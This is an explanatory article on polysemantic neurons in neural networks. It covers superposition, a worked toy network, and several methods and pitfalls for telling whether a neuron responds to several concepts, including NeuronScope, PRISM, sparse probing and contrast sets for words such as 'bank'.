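# Polysemantic neurons: separating the circuits that share a neuron by context

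## What a polysemantic neuron is and why circuits share neurons

A polysemantic neuron is a unit of an artificial neural network that responds to two or more seemingly unrelated concepts, such as cats and cars, while a monosemantic neuron responds to only one. Polysemantic neurons are an obstacle in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings, because they prevent researchers from simply naming every neuron and reading the network as a wiring diagram. Naming works for some neurons in image models, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that neurons matching a single clean concept seem to be rare in large language models.

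A neuron takes a weighted sum of numbers from earlier in the network, passes the sum through a simple function, and outputs one number, its activation. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. In a language model, each neuron has one activation per token, which is a word or part of a word.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define a concept as a distinct unit of information that can be identified again across different instances or contexts. Many papers call this a "feature" instead. "A dog" is a concept, and so is "the colour red". The word "bank" is not, because it can express either of two concepts, the financial institution or the edge of a river, and only the surrounding sentence shows which is meant. For a language model, the context is the text before and around a token. For an image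 model, it is the image.

A circuit is a part of the network, made of units and their connections, that causes a given behaviour. In early work on image models, the word was used more loosely for any set of closely linked units and the weights between them. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, describe a later, stricter use, in which the circuit must also come close to reproducing the full model's performance on some narrow task.

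### The cat and car neuron

The best-known polysemantic neuron is 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported in *Zoom In* that it responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualisation, which optimises an image to increase a neuron's activation, gave no evidence that these share a subtle visual property. It produced cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common element. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, explains the reasoning with a hypothetical shared property: if the neuron detected "sleekness", snakes and ferrets should also activate it, but in experiments of this kind only cats and cars do.

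Dreyer and colleagues found similar neurons in ResNet50, another image classifier. One responds to both lipstick and wild boars, and another to both hedge mazes and toy-sized terriers, as Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) recount in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*.

Polysemantic neurons make the connections between neurons harder to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 connections between meanings, which nobody can examine one at a time.

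The same essay describes a neuron in one layer of InceptionV1 that detects cars and little else, by looking for windows above wheels. The next layer spreads the car information across a number of neurons that mainly detect dogs, and has no equally clean car detector. The network therefore mixed cars with dogs after it had already separated them, which makes it hard to argue that the neurons are mixed because the two detection tasks are inseparable. Olah and colleagues suggested that mixing saves neurons, and that it does no harm as long as cars and dogs do not appear together.

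### A toy network with two neurons and three concepts

A network small enough to check by hand shows how this can work. It has three inputs, cat, car and boat, each equal to 1 if the image contains the thing and 0 if it does not. They feed two neurons:

- N1 = ReLU(cat + car)
- N2 = ReLU(car + boat)

Three readouts then try to recover the concepts from the two activations:

- cat = ReLU(N1 − N2)
- boat = ReLU(N2 − N1)
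- car = ReLU(N1 + N2 − 1)

Both neurons are polysemantic. N1 responds to cats and cars, N2 to cars and boats.

Two neurons can distinguish the three concepts without error when each concept appears alone. With only a cat, N1 is 1 and N2 is 0, so the cat readout is 1. The boat readout would be −1, but ReLU makes it 0, and the car readout is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. With only a boat, the values of N1 and N2 are swapped, so the boat readout is 1 and the other two are 0. With only a car, both neurons are 1, so N1 − N2 and N2 − N1 are both 0, and the car readout is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

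| Image contains | N1 | N2 | cat readout | boat readout | car readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| boat | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| cat and car | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| car and boat | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| cat and boat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| all three | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

If an image contains both a cat and a boat, the cat sets N1 to 1, the boat sets N2 to 1, and the readouts detect only a car. A car alone produces the same two activations, so no readout of these neurons could distinguish the two images. When an image contains a cat and a car, or a car and a boat, the readouts identify the right objects, but the car readout is 2 instead of 1.

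The toy network also illustrates three tools that researchers use on real networks. The first is attribution, an estimate of how much one unit contributed to another unit's activation, or to the output, on a given input. On a car image, N1 equals 1, and all of that activation comes from the car input. On a cat image, all of it comes from the cat input. Attribution is only an estimate because contributions do not always add up. On the car image, the car readout is 1, but removing either N1 or N2 alone reduces it to 0, so each neuron seems to account for all of it. Attribution methods handle such cases differently, and Barez and colleagues note that they can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction.

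Ablation means replacing a unit's activation with zero or its average to see what changes. Setting N1 to zero on a cat image makes every readout 0. Doing the same on a car image leaves only N2 active, at 1, so the readouts indicate a boat.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a concept from activations. A probe trained on N1 alone cannot distinguish cats from cars, because N1 is 1 for both, but adding N2 lets it distinguish them. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but testing whether the network uses it requires an intervention such as ablation.

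Barez and colleagues define a neuron as polysemantic if its activation is large for two distinct concepts and intervening on those activations changes the behaviour associated with each. N1 meets this definition, since ablating it removes the cat from a cat image and the car from a car image. For many published examples, including 4e:55, the evidence is mainly that the neuron activates strongly for distinct concepts.

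### Superposition, and why rare meetings make it cheap

In superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern across shared neurons. In the toy example, the patterns across neurons (N1, N2) are (1, 0) for cat, (1, 1) for car and (0, 1) for boat. Three patterns in two dimensions cannot all be at right angles to each other, so some overlap. This overlap causes interference, in which the pattern for cat also partly registers as car.

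To compare error rates with and without sharing, suppose each of the three things appears in an image with probability p, independently of the others. The toy network names the wrong set of things exactly when a cat and a boat appear together, with or without a car, which happens with probability p². A network that gives cats and cars a neuron each and ignores boats is wrong whenever there is a boat, which happens with probability p. If p is one in a hundred, the network that shares neurons fails on one image in 10,000 and the other fails on one in 100. This count favors sharing because it doesn't treat the car readouts of 2 as errors. If any wrong number counts as an error, the toy network fails whenever two or more things appear, with probability 3p² − 2p³. That is about three images in 10,000 at the same p, and sharing then has the lower error rate only while p is below one half.

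Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work out an even smaller case, in which a single number stores two concepts, one as +1 and the other as −1. Two ReLU readouts recover the positive and negative parts. If each concept is present with probability p, the expected squared error is 2p², compared with p for a code that stores one concept and drops the other, so sharing again has the lower error when p is below one half. The ReLU is essential. As p shrinks, the share of each concept's variance that the ReLU readouts recover approaches 100 per cent, whereas the best linear readout recovers only 50 per cent however rare the concepts are. A poor linear-probe score is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent.

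These networks were constructed rather than trained. Elhage and colleagues tested whether training would find such a solution. They generated artificial inputs in which each concept was zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. They trained a small network to compress the inputs into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them through a ReLU, penalising errors more heavily on the more important concepts. With five concepts and two dimensions, the result depended on S. When all concepts were usually present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80 per cent sparsity it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the concepts in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

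The mathematics behind this is a balance of two terms. For a network without the ReLU, the training loss behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

where Wᵢ is the pattern for concept i and Iᵢ its importance. The first sum shrinks as more concepts get a pattern of full length. The second grows with every overlap, and in a linear network it always cancels the gain from squeezing in an extra concept. ReLU changes the second sum. If only one concept is present, a negative overlap pushes the other readouts below zero, ReLU clips them, and the overlap costs nothing. The toy's boat readout of −1 on a cat image is an instance. Overlaps do real damage when several concepts are present at once, and inputs with k concepts present carry a weight that falls off as (1 − S)ᵏ. For rare concepts almost all of the loss comes from inputs with one concept or none. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026)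 draws the practical corollary that rare concepts are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions.

Elhage and colleagues measure how much room a concept gets by dividing the squared length of its pattern by the sum of all patterns' squared overlaps with that pattern's direction, its own included. A concept with a dimension to itself scores 1. In the toy, cat and boat score 1/2 each and car scores 2/3, for a total of 5/3. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) explains that the total can never exceed the number of dimensions, here 2, so once the space is fully used, one concept can gain room only if another loses it. Three patterns at 120 degrees would score 2/3 each and use the space fully. Shi and colleagues show that this triangle also recovers any single concept exactly at any strength, whereas the toy misses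 a car at half strength. But when all three concepts are equally present in the triangle, their patterns cancel and the result looks like an empty input.

The most useful of the experiments for separating circuits by context tested which concepts share a dimension. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks on concepts that always occurred together and on concepts that never did. The networks tended to represent concepts that occurred together at right angles, where they do not interfere, and concepts that never did as opposite directions along a shared dimension. If large models do the same, the meanings that share a neuron will tend to come from different contexts. However, Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over from their toy models to real networks.

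### Polysemanticity without superposition

Superposition is an explanation for the polysemanticity that researchers observe. If a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons, some neuron must take part in representing at least two of them. But a neuron can also respond to several concepts in a layer that has more neurons than concepts, so polysemanticity alone does not prove superposition.

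The simplest way for neurons to become polysemantic is for the concepts to lie at an angle to them. Shi and colleagues start with two neurons that each represent one concept, then rotate the concepts by 45 degrees so that both neurons respond to both. The concepts' patterns are still at right angles and no information is lost, so rotating back separates them again. No rotation can give the cat, car and boat network one neuron per concept.

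How much polysemanticity to expect depends on the layer. Where only linear steps follow, one can rotate the activations and undo the rotation in the next set of weights without changing what the network computes, so concepts have no reason to line up with single neurons. An activation function such as ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the activations before it would generally change the result. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis, which encourages concepts to align with neurons but does not guarantee it. Solinsky and Pakhomov put more weight on rotation and treat polysemanticity as a consequence of elementary linear algebra, but they also grant that activation functions concentrate meaning in individual neurons to some degree.

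A second possibility is that the researcher's list contains the wrong concepts. In the toy example, N1 is on for cats and cars, and N2 is on for cars and boats. Somebody who had never seen the formulas might call N1 "found on land" and N2 "vehicle". A cat then has only the first property, a boat only the second, and a car both. On this reading, each neuron has one meaning and the code is compositional, because the network expresses "car" by combining two simpler concepts. The activations for cat, car and boat fit both descriptions, so deciding between them would require showing the network other things, such as a horse and an aeroplane.

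A network can also encode concepts nonlinearly, so that no single direction represents a concept. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) disagrees with Elhage and colleagues' assumption that one direction represents one concept. Saphra and Wiegreffe raise a related difficulty for language, where concepts can combine nonlinearly according to a sentence's underlying structure, which makes them hard to isolate neuron by neuron.

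Finally, sharing can be an accident of training. In the research report *Incidental polysemanticity*, which also became the workshop paper *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues studied a network with n concepts and at least n neurons, so no concept needed to share. The weights are random before training, so for each concept, some neuron happens to correlate with it slightly better than the others. Training amplifies this difference, and with an added penalty that pushes activations towards zero, that neuron ends up representing the whole concept alone.

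Two concepts have the same leading neuron with probability 1/m, where m is the number of neurons. In half of those collisions, the two weights have the same sign, so the concepts interfere and training pushes one or both off the neuron. In the other half, the signs are opposite and the ReLU in the output keeps the concepts from interfering, so training leaves both on the neuron. There are about n²/2 pairs among n concepts, so this predicts roughly n²/4m polysemantic neurons. For 256 concepts, that means 64 shared neurons in a layer of 256, and still 4 in a layer of 4,096. The experiments across this range fitted the prediction fairly well. Widening the layer is therefore a poor way to remove accidental sharing, which persists until the number of neurons is around the square of the number of concepts.

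One commenter on the report objected that no two concepts ever appeared together in the training data, and predicted that the effect would shrink sharply, perhaps to nothing, if they sometimes did. The researchers agreed that the result depends on this assumption but argued that it was fairly realistic, because most unrelated concepts rarely appear together. They had not measured how the rate of neuron sharing changes when concepts appear together more often. They also left open whether most polysemanticity in real networks is necessary or accidental, and whether one could tell which it is from the trained network alone.

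### The shared-node hypothesis

Separating circuits by context relies on the hypothesis that a neuron has several meanings because several circuits pass through it, and that the context determines which of them is active. This hypothesis could hold under any of the explanations above.

In the toy example, one circuit runs from the cat input through N1 to the cat readout, and another runs from the car input through N1 and N2 to the car readout. The shared node, N1, has an activation of 1 on both a cat image and a car image, so its activation alone is not enough to tell which circuit is active. Upstream attribution distinguishes the circuits by assigning the whole activation to the cat input on a cat image and to the car input on a car image. Researchers have developed an algorithm that sorts a real neuron's inputs by these attributions and splits the neuron into virtual neurons, one per circuit.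 This approach explains the original neuron, unlike methods that replace neurons with learned features.

The hypothesis requires the circuits to take different routes into the neuron and to be active mostly at different times. The second requirement has some theoretical support. Concepts that never occur together have been found to tend to share a dimension, and Lecomte and colleagues remark that sharing can be harmless when two concepts never occur in the same context and the context can be used to tell them apart.

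The hypothesis depends little on whether neurons came to be shared through lack of room, rotation or chance, since in each case different inputs can drive a neuron for different concepts. A compositional code is a bigger problem for it. Suppose N1 meant "found on land" in a larger network. Earlier neurons for fur would drive it on cat images and earlier neurons for wheels would drive it on car images, so sorting by upstream attribution would split one meaning into two. A claim that a neuron has two meanings therefore needs evidence about how the rest of the network uses its activation, as well as evidence of different upstream causes.

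In the image with a cat and a boat, N1's activation comes entirely from the cat, so someone who traces its inputs upstream will assign it to the cat circuit. This tracing would also reveal that there is no car in the image, which the activations of N1 and N2 cannot. But N1 helps produce the answer "car", so someone who traces its downstream effects on the output will assign it to the car circuit.

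## How to tell whether a neuron responds to several concepts

The most direct way to find out what a neuron responds to is to run many inputs through the network and look at the ones that activate it. If the neuron may be polysemantic, the work has four steps:

1. Collect inputs that activate the neuron.
2. Group them by meaning.
3. Describe each group in words.
4. Check each description on new inputs, including some that should leave the neuron inactive.

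For N1 in the toy network, the first step yields pictures of cats and cars, and the second sorts them into two groups. The fourth step catches descriptions that are too broad. For example, "a physical object" fits everything that activates N1, but it also fits boats, which don't activate it.

Early automated work left out the grouping. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe in *Understanding Large Language Models* how Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 in 2023 to write explanations for the neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller language model. For more than 1,000 neurons, the explanation correlated with the real activations at 0.8 or better, but for the vast majority it did not capture what the neuron did. Keller and Eisenmann list polysemantic neurons among the reasons.

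### Strongest activations or the whole range

Researchers often look only at the inputs that activate a neuron most. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), for example, uses the standard ten highest-activating sentences for each unit. This method can miss a concept completely. Suppose a neuron's activation is about 10 on pictures of cats and about 4 on pictures of cars. If the collection has enough cats, even the top 200 pictures will all be cats.

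Sampling at random from all the inputs that activate a neuron can reveal the different concepts it responds to, but it can still miss a rare one. If a concept accounts for 5 per cent of the activating inputs, a random sample of 20 misses it with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. It takes 59 examples to bring that probability below 5 per cent.

Polysemantic neurons appear more common when researchers examine the full range of activations instead of only the highest. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divided the activations of each neuron in an image classifier into five ranges, from weakest to strongest. For each range, they searched for the combination of labelled concepts that best matched the active parts of the images. One neuron matched windmills, closets and amusement parks in different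 ranges. Earlier researchers had judged 31 per cent of neurons polysemantic from their highest activations alone. Using the full range, La Rosa and colleagues judged about 85 per cent of the 128 neurons they inspected to be polysemantic, though they warn that the judgement is subjective.

Weak activations are also less informative. In the lowest of the five ranges, 93 per cent of the labels were generic, such as "black or blue or grey", and the same labels appeared when La Rosa and colleagues ran their method on untrained networks. If such labels counted as extra concepts, the 85 per cent figure would be too high.

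*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found a trade-off in describing learned features, which are units of a second network trained to stand in for neurons. Descriptions written from the strongest examples were specific but failed on weaker activations, while descriptions written from the whole range were too broad. A single description of a polysemantic neuron has the same problem, because it must either leave out a concept or be broad enough to cover them all. Grouping the examples first and describing each group separately avoids this problem.

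Recent studies of learned features combine the two kinds of sample. *DECODE* (2026) takes five examples from each quarter of the activation range. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses five from each quarter plus up to ten of the strongest examples, then tests the descriptions on separate articles. The test includes random inactive examples and harder ones, where the feature is inactive but a similar feature is active. A description that is slightly too broad may pass on the random examples but fail on the harder ones.

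Sampling by strength matters even more if different concepts occupy different parts of a neuron's range. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) sorted texts by labels such as "sports" and "business" and plotted each neuron's activations separately for each label. The curves were usually bell-shaped, with different averages. They overlapped little for the neurons that responded most strongly to a label, but substantially in early layers. The paper uses "neurons" to mean components of a layer's output rather than units behind an activation function. In *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons*, Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025) propose instead that a neuron inherits several categories from the previous layer, and that the zone that matters most to the model lies where those categories intersect. A sample from the top of the range would favour one concept on the first account,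 but could contain inputs that combine several on the second.

### A neuron's apparent meaning can change with the dataset

Even a careful sample can be misleading because it comes from a particular collection of text. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed this in BERT, an early language model. The final layer of BERT represents a whole sentence with 768 numbers, and the paper treated each number as a neuron.

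The sentences that most activated neuron 221 differed across three collections of text. In questions from Quora, they were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and opened with a date. In novels, they described characters pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of pockets and bags. Anyone who used only one collection would have had a neat description of the neuron that didn't fit the other two.

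To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of ten sentences from four datasets without revealing how they had chosen each set. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets that most activated a neuron, compared with 14 per cent of random sets. Neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

That looks like polysemanticity, but one of the controls makes it doubtful. The researchers also ranked sentences by random directions, meaning random weighted sums of all 768 numbers, and annotators found patterns in 82 per cent of the resulting top-ten sets. There is no reason to expect a random direction to represent a concept, so a pattern among a neuron's top ten sentences is weak evidence that the neuron represents one.

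Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute most of the effect to geometry. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the far end of any direction tend to be neighbours and share a topic. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the topic at the far end differs between datasets. Annotators added some error too, since some found patterns much more readily than others.

Testing new inputs can help distinguish a polysemantic neuron from the illusion. If neuron 221 really responds to questions about songs, new questions about songs from any dataset should activate it more than other sentences do. If the top ten merely happened to be neighbours, other questions about songs may not activate it at all. The fourth step of the procedure therefore needs new inputs, preferably from another dataset.

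Some patterns hold across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a word's frequency rises or falls steadily as a neuron's activation increases. Within a single dataset, it did for 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs, compared with about 1.7 per cent expected by chance. The pattern held in every dataset for only 1.9 per cent of pairs, but this is still far more than chance would produce in all four.

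### NeuronScope: splitting and refining descriptions

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) automates the procedure for language models. It first searches chatbot conversations and web pages for the texts that most strongly activate a neuron. GPT-4o then reads these texts, with the activating words marked, and writes broad explanations that include every plausible cue.

GPT-4o then splits the explanations into single conditions, each a sentence beginning "This neuron activates when". Another model converts each condition into a vector, so that conditions with similar meanings lie close together. A clustering algorithm groups these vectors without a preset number of groups, and the condition nearest the centre of each group becomes that group's description.

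The last stage refines each description against the neuron's measured activations. A version of Llama trained for the task uses the description to predict how strongly the neuron will activate on texts that weren't used to write the description. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. GPT-4o then uses the earlier descriptions and their scores to propose eight new ones. The best of the eight goes forward, and the process runs for up to five rounds.

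Liu and colleagues tested this on the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers of three models. The ranges below cover the four layers.

| Model | Score without refinement | Score with refinement | Descriptions per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 | 4.5–5.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 | 2.2–2.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 | 2.3–2.4 |

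Refinement raised the score by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer. Still, a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation in a neuron's activation. Refinement also selects descriptions by this same score, so part of the gain may be luck unless the final scores come from texts not used for selection.

Liu and colleagues score NeuronScope only against a version of it without the refinement stage. They also compare it with an earlier method that writes one description per neuron, but only by printing examples side by side. The scores therefore support refining descriptions, but they do not measure how much it helps to give a neuron several descriptions.

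The number of descriptions is also a poor count of concepts. In one of the paper's examples, neuron 8893 in layer 5 of Llama, the first explanations mentioned words for calculation, the starts of comments and lines of code, and faulty code. The final list has six descriptions, all about programming, but three concern the "#" symbol or the start of a comment and arguably describe one concept. The list also omits calculation, the subject of the first explanation.

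### PRISM: grouping the texts themselves

NeuronScope groups descriptions, so a concept that GPT-4o misses in the first stage cannot be recovered later. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method, PRISM, that groups the activating texts before describing them. PRISM takes 1,000 excerpts spread across the top 1 per cent of a neuron's average activations, converts them into vectors that represent their meaning, and sorts them into five clusters. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro then describes each cluster from the 20 excerpts that activate the neuron most strongly.

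Every neuron gets five descriptions, however many concepts it responds to, so Kopf and colleagues measure how similar the descriptions are and treat low similarity as a sign of polysemanticity. One neuron in GPT-2 XL, which an earlier list had marked as possibly monosemantic, received descriptions that included quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles. For another neuron, nearly all the descriptions mentioned units of time.

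To check a description, Gemini writes ten new texts that fit it, and the researchers compare the neuron's activations on these with its activations on 1,000 unrelated texts. The AUC score is the probability that a text fitting the description activates the neuron more than an unrelated one does, so chance level is 0.5. This comes closer to the test needed to guard against Bolukbasi's illusion, because the ten texts do not come from the original dataset.

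On 60 neurons from GPT-2 XL, the best of PRISM's five descriptions scored 0.85 on average, against 0.64 for the single descriptions by Bills and colleagues. But counting only the best of five favors PRISM. When Kopf and colleagues gave each neuron descriptions that belonged to other neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65. All five of PRISM's descriptions for the right neuron also averaged 0.65, about the same as the older method. So PRISM usually produces at least one description that fits well, but many of the others fit loosely or not at all.

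Poor descriptions can make a neuron look polysemantic, since five poor descriptions will also differ from each other. In Llama 3.1 8B, the descriptions of a neuron were often nearly as dissimilar as random ones. This could mean that the model's neurons are highly polysemantic, but the descriptions had an average AUC of 0.52, so many of them may be wrong.

Kopf and colleagues also sampled lower activations. Descriptions from the top quarter of activations scored as well as those from the top 1 per cent. The best of five descriptions from the bottom quarter scored 0.69, almost the same as descriptions of randomly assembled clusters (0.68). This result and the generic labels in La Rosa's image classifier both suggest that the weakest activations carry little that anyone can describe. However, the test favours concepts that activate the neuron strongly, because texts about a concept that raises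 the activation only slightly are hard to tell from the unrelated texts.

Both methods group inputs by meaning rather than by the circuit that drives the neuron. Two clusters may also differ in vocabulary, so the neuron may be responding to particular words in one of them rather than to its meaning.

### Sparse probing: starting from the concept

One can also start with a concept and search for the neurons that respond to it. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) did this with sparse probes, which use at most k neurons. It tested over 100 concepts on seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

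The researcher first labels tokens or passages by whether they have the concept. A quick filter keeps the neurons whose average activation differs most between the two groups. For small k, an exact algorithm can then find the best set of k neurons. For larger k, Gurnee and colleagues trained a probe on many neurons, dropped those with the smallest weights, and repeated this until k remained. The final probe computes

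P(concept) = σ(w₁a₁ + … + wₖaₖ + b)

where the a's are the activations of the chosen neurons, the w's and b are learned numbers, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. They then test it on new text.

Comparing probes that use different numbers of neurons, k, indicates how many neurons the concept is spread over. In the toy network, a probe on N1 alone confuses cats with cars, but a probe on both neurons does not.

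Gurnee and colleagues found a similar arrangement in the early layers of real models. They probed for 21 compound words, such as "social security", whose meanings differ from those of their parts. Many single neurons seemed to detect a compound almost perfectly, activating on it but not when either word was paired with a different one. On a much wider range of text, however, the same neurons also activated on many unrelated word combinations. For "social security", they found three such neurons in one layer. Each sometimes activated more strongly on other phrases, but the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from other text, because the other phrases that activated one neuron did not strongly activate all three.

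Word combinations suit this kind of sharing because only one pair of words can end at a given token, so no two pairs activate the neuron at the same token. Gurnee and colleagues describe the result as the first example of neurons in superposition in a real language model. Relying on top examples would also be misleading for one of these early neurons. In a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on a fragment of German words beginning "Schönhe", although many other inputs also activate it.

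Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in the middle layers that seemed to have a single meaning, tied to the context of a whole passage. One activated on French text. Another activated on the word "return" only in Go code, although many other programming languages use it too. They call these context neurons, and suggest that these neurons help the model tell apart tokens that look the same but mean different things.

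It is extremely difficult to prove that a neuron has only one meaning, because a sufficiently rare second concept would not show up in random samples or averages. One neuron that responds to French also activated on French names in other languages. Another neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with a score above 0.95 out of 1, yet paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of the rest were on section titles.

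For example, suppose the probe's data has 1,000 tokens from paper titles and 1,000 random tokens, ten of which come from section titles. If the neuron activates on both kinds of title, about 99 per cent of its activations are on paper titles. If section titles are as common as paper titles in ordinary text, the figure there would be about 50 per cent. The random tokens include too few section titles to reveal the second concept, just as random inactive examples can let an overly broad description pass.

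A concept that needs several neurons is not necessarily in superposition. A probe for athletes might combine one neuron for footballers with another for baseball players, each with a clear meaning. Gurnee and colleagues suggest checking which neurons activate together, since only one of these two would activate for each athlete. The check fails for a concept such as "living female footballer", because a model could represent it by activating separate neurons for "living", "female" and "plays football" at once.

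A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe finds. Suppose the toy network had a third neuron, N3 = ReLU(cat), with no connection to any readout. A probe on N3 would detect cats perfectly, but setting N3 to zero wouldn't change the network's output. In a real network, a neuron may carry information that later layers don't use, or it may activate on a concept only because it responds to something that usually occurs with that concept.

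Gurnee and colleagues therefore also ablated their context neurons. In the smallest model, setting the French neuron to zero raised the prediction error on French text by 8 per cent on average and barely changed it on other text, so the model was using that neuron. In the largest model, ablating one context neuron raised the error by only 0.2 per cent. That model has about 524,000 neurons, compared with 12,000 in the smallest, and other neurons may carry the same information. A sparse probe can miss these duplicates because including a second neuron with the same information doesn't improve its predictions.

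## Choosing contexts that separate meanings from words

Suppose a neuron in a language model activates on the word "bank" in sentences about loans and in sentences about rivers. The neuron may be polysemantic, or it may respond only to the word "bank", in which case it has one meaning. Grouping the sentences by meaning can't distinguish these possibilities, because it gives two clusters either way. To find out, a researcher needs both these sentences and others that express the same two meanings with different words, such as "lender" and "shore".

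Inputs like these form a contrast set. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) uses the term for test examples that experts alter slightly so that the correct answer changes. For a neuron, the alteration should change only the concept, which is hard with natural text because other things tend to change with it.

### What can pass for a concept

Position in the text is one thing that can be mistaken for meaning. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied OPT, a family of models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They found neurons whose activity depends mostly, and sometimes entirely, on a token's position in the text. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten such neurons together cover every position. If "bank" is usually the second word in the river sentences and the tenth in the loan sentences, a neuron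 like this could appear to distinguish the two meanings.

Topic is harder to control. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, kept the current word fixed as "the" and used the weights of GPT-2 Small to work out which first-layer neurons depend on the surrounding text. One of them separates Commonwealth from American English, with words such as "colour" and "London" pushing it in the opposite direction from "color" and "Texas". Such a neuron could separate loan sentences from river sentences at any word, including "bank". One way to detect this is to measure the same neuron at a neutral word, such as a "the" after the topic clue.

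Length and layout can mislead too. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) examines probes meant to detect whether a prompt is testing the model or asking for help. Researchers usually train these probes on benchmark questions and chat messages, which also differ in length and layout. Devbunova matched the lengths by sorting the benchmark questions into 30 length bands and drawing an equal number of chat messages from each. The probe still labelled 94.5 per cent of chat messages as tests when they were rewritten in a benchmark layout. Training on all four combinations of purpose and layout cut this to 7.2 per cent, although the new probe may partly have learned to recognise the four collections of text.

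In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) met a similar problem with shared words. They studied learned features that were more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. Inserting a few of the words most associated with a feature into ordinary text raised the activation of 45 to 90 per cent of these features, depending on the model, layer and dataset, and counting small effects. They then took 248 of the remaining features and had a language model write counterexamples. For each feature, the model produced text without reasoning that activated it and paraphrases of reasoning that didn't. None of the 248 qualified as a feature for reasoning itself.

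### Four conditions for "bank"

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured how much of the overlap between two meanings comes from the word they share. (In linguistics, polysemy is when one word has several meanings.) Their design independently varies whether a pair shares the same word and whether it shares the same meaning. Each example below is paired with the sentence "To ask about a loan, she went to the bank."

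| Word | Meaning | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| same | same | To pay in his wages, he went to the bank. |
| same | different | To watch the otters, she went to the bank. |
| different | same | To ask about a loan, she went to the lender. |
| different | different | To mend her shoe, she went to the cobbler. |

For each pair, Ait Hou and Hwa recorded the neurons' activations at the target word and calculated their cosine similarity. This is 1 when the two lists of activations have the same proportions and 0 when they are at right angles. Averaging over many pairs gives four numbers, which they combine into the lexical contribution ratio:

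R = (S_word − S_meaning) / (S_both − S_neither)

Here S_word is the average similarity of pairs that share only the word, S_meaning is the average for pairs that share only the meaning, and the other two terms are the averages for pairs that share both or neither. If the averages are 0.4 for word only, 0.2 for meaning only, 0.5 for both and 0.1 for neither, then R = (0.4 − 0.2) / (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.5.

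A ratio R of 0 means that word and meaning contribute equally, and 1 means that the word accounts for the whole effect. If the two effects are additive, the word's share of the combined effect is (1 + R)/2, not R. In the example, sharing the word adds 0.3 to the similarity and sharing the meaning adds 0.1, so the word contributes three quarters of the combined effect, although R is only one half. Ait Hou and Hwa checked whether the effects are additive and found a departure of less than 0.04. That is small compared with the gap of about 0.12 between the word-only and meaning-only pairs in GPT-2, but about as large as the gap in their biggest model.

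The sentences came from SemCor, a collection in which people have marked the meaning of each word. Ait Hou and Hwa chose 407 nouns and verbs, with 5 to 15 sentences for each of two meanings. Only 251 of the words had a usable synonym. In all nine models they tested, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, sharing a word produced more overlap than sharing a meaning. In LLaMA-2-70B, the largest, the average similarity was 0.117 for a shared word and 0.076 for a shared meaning.

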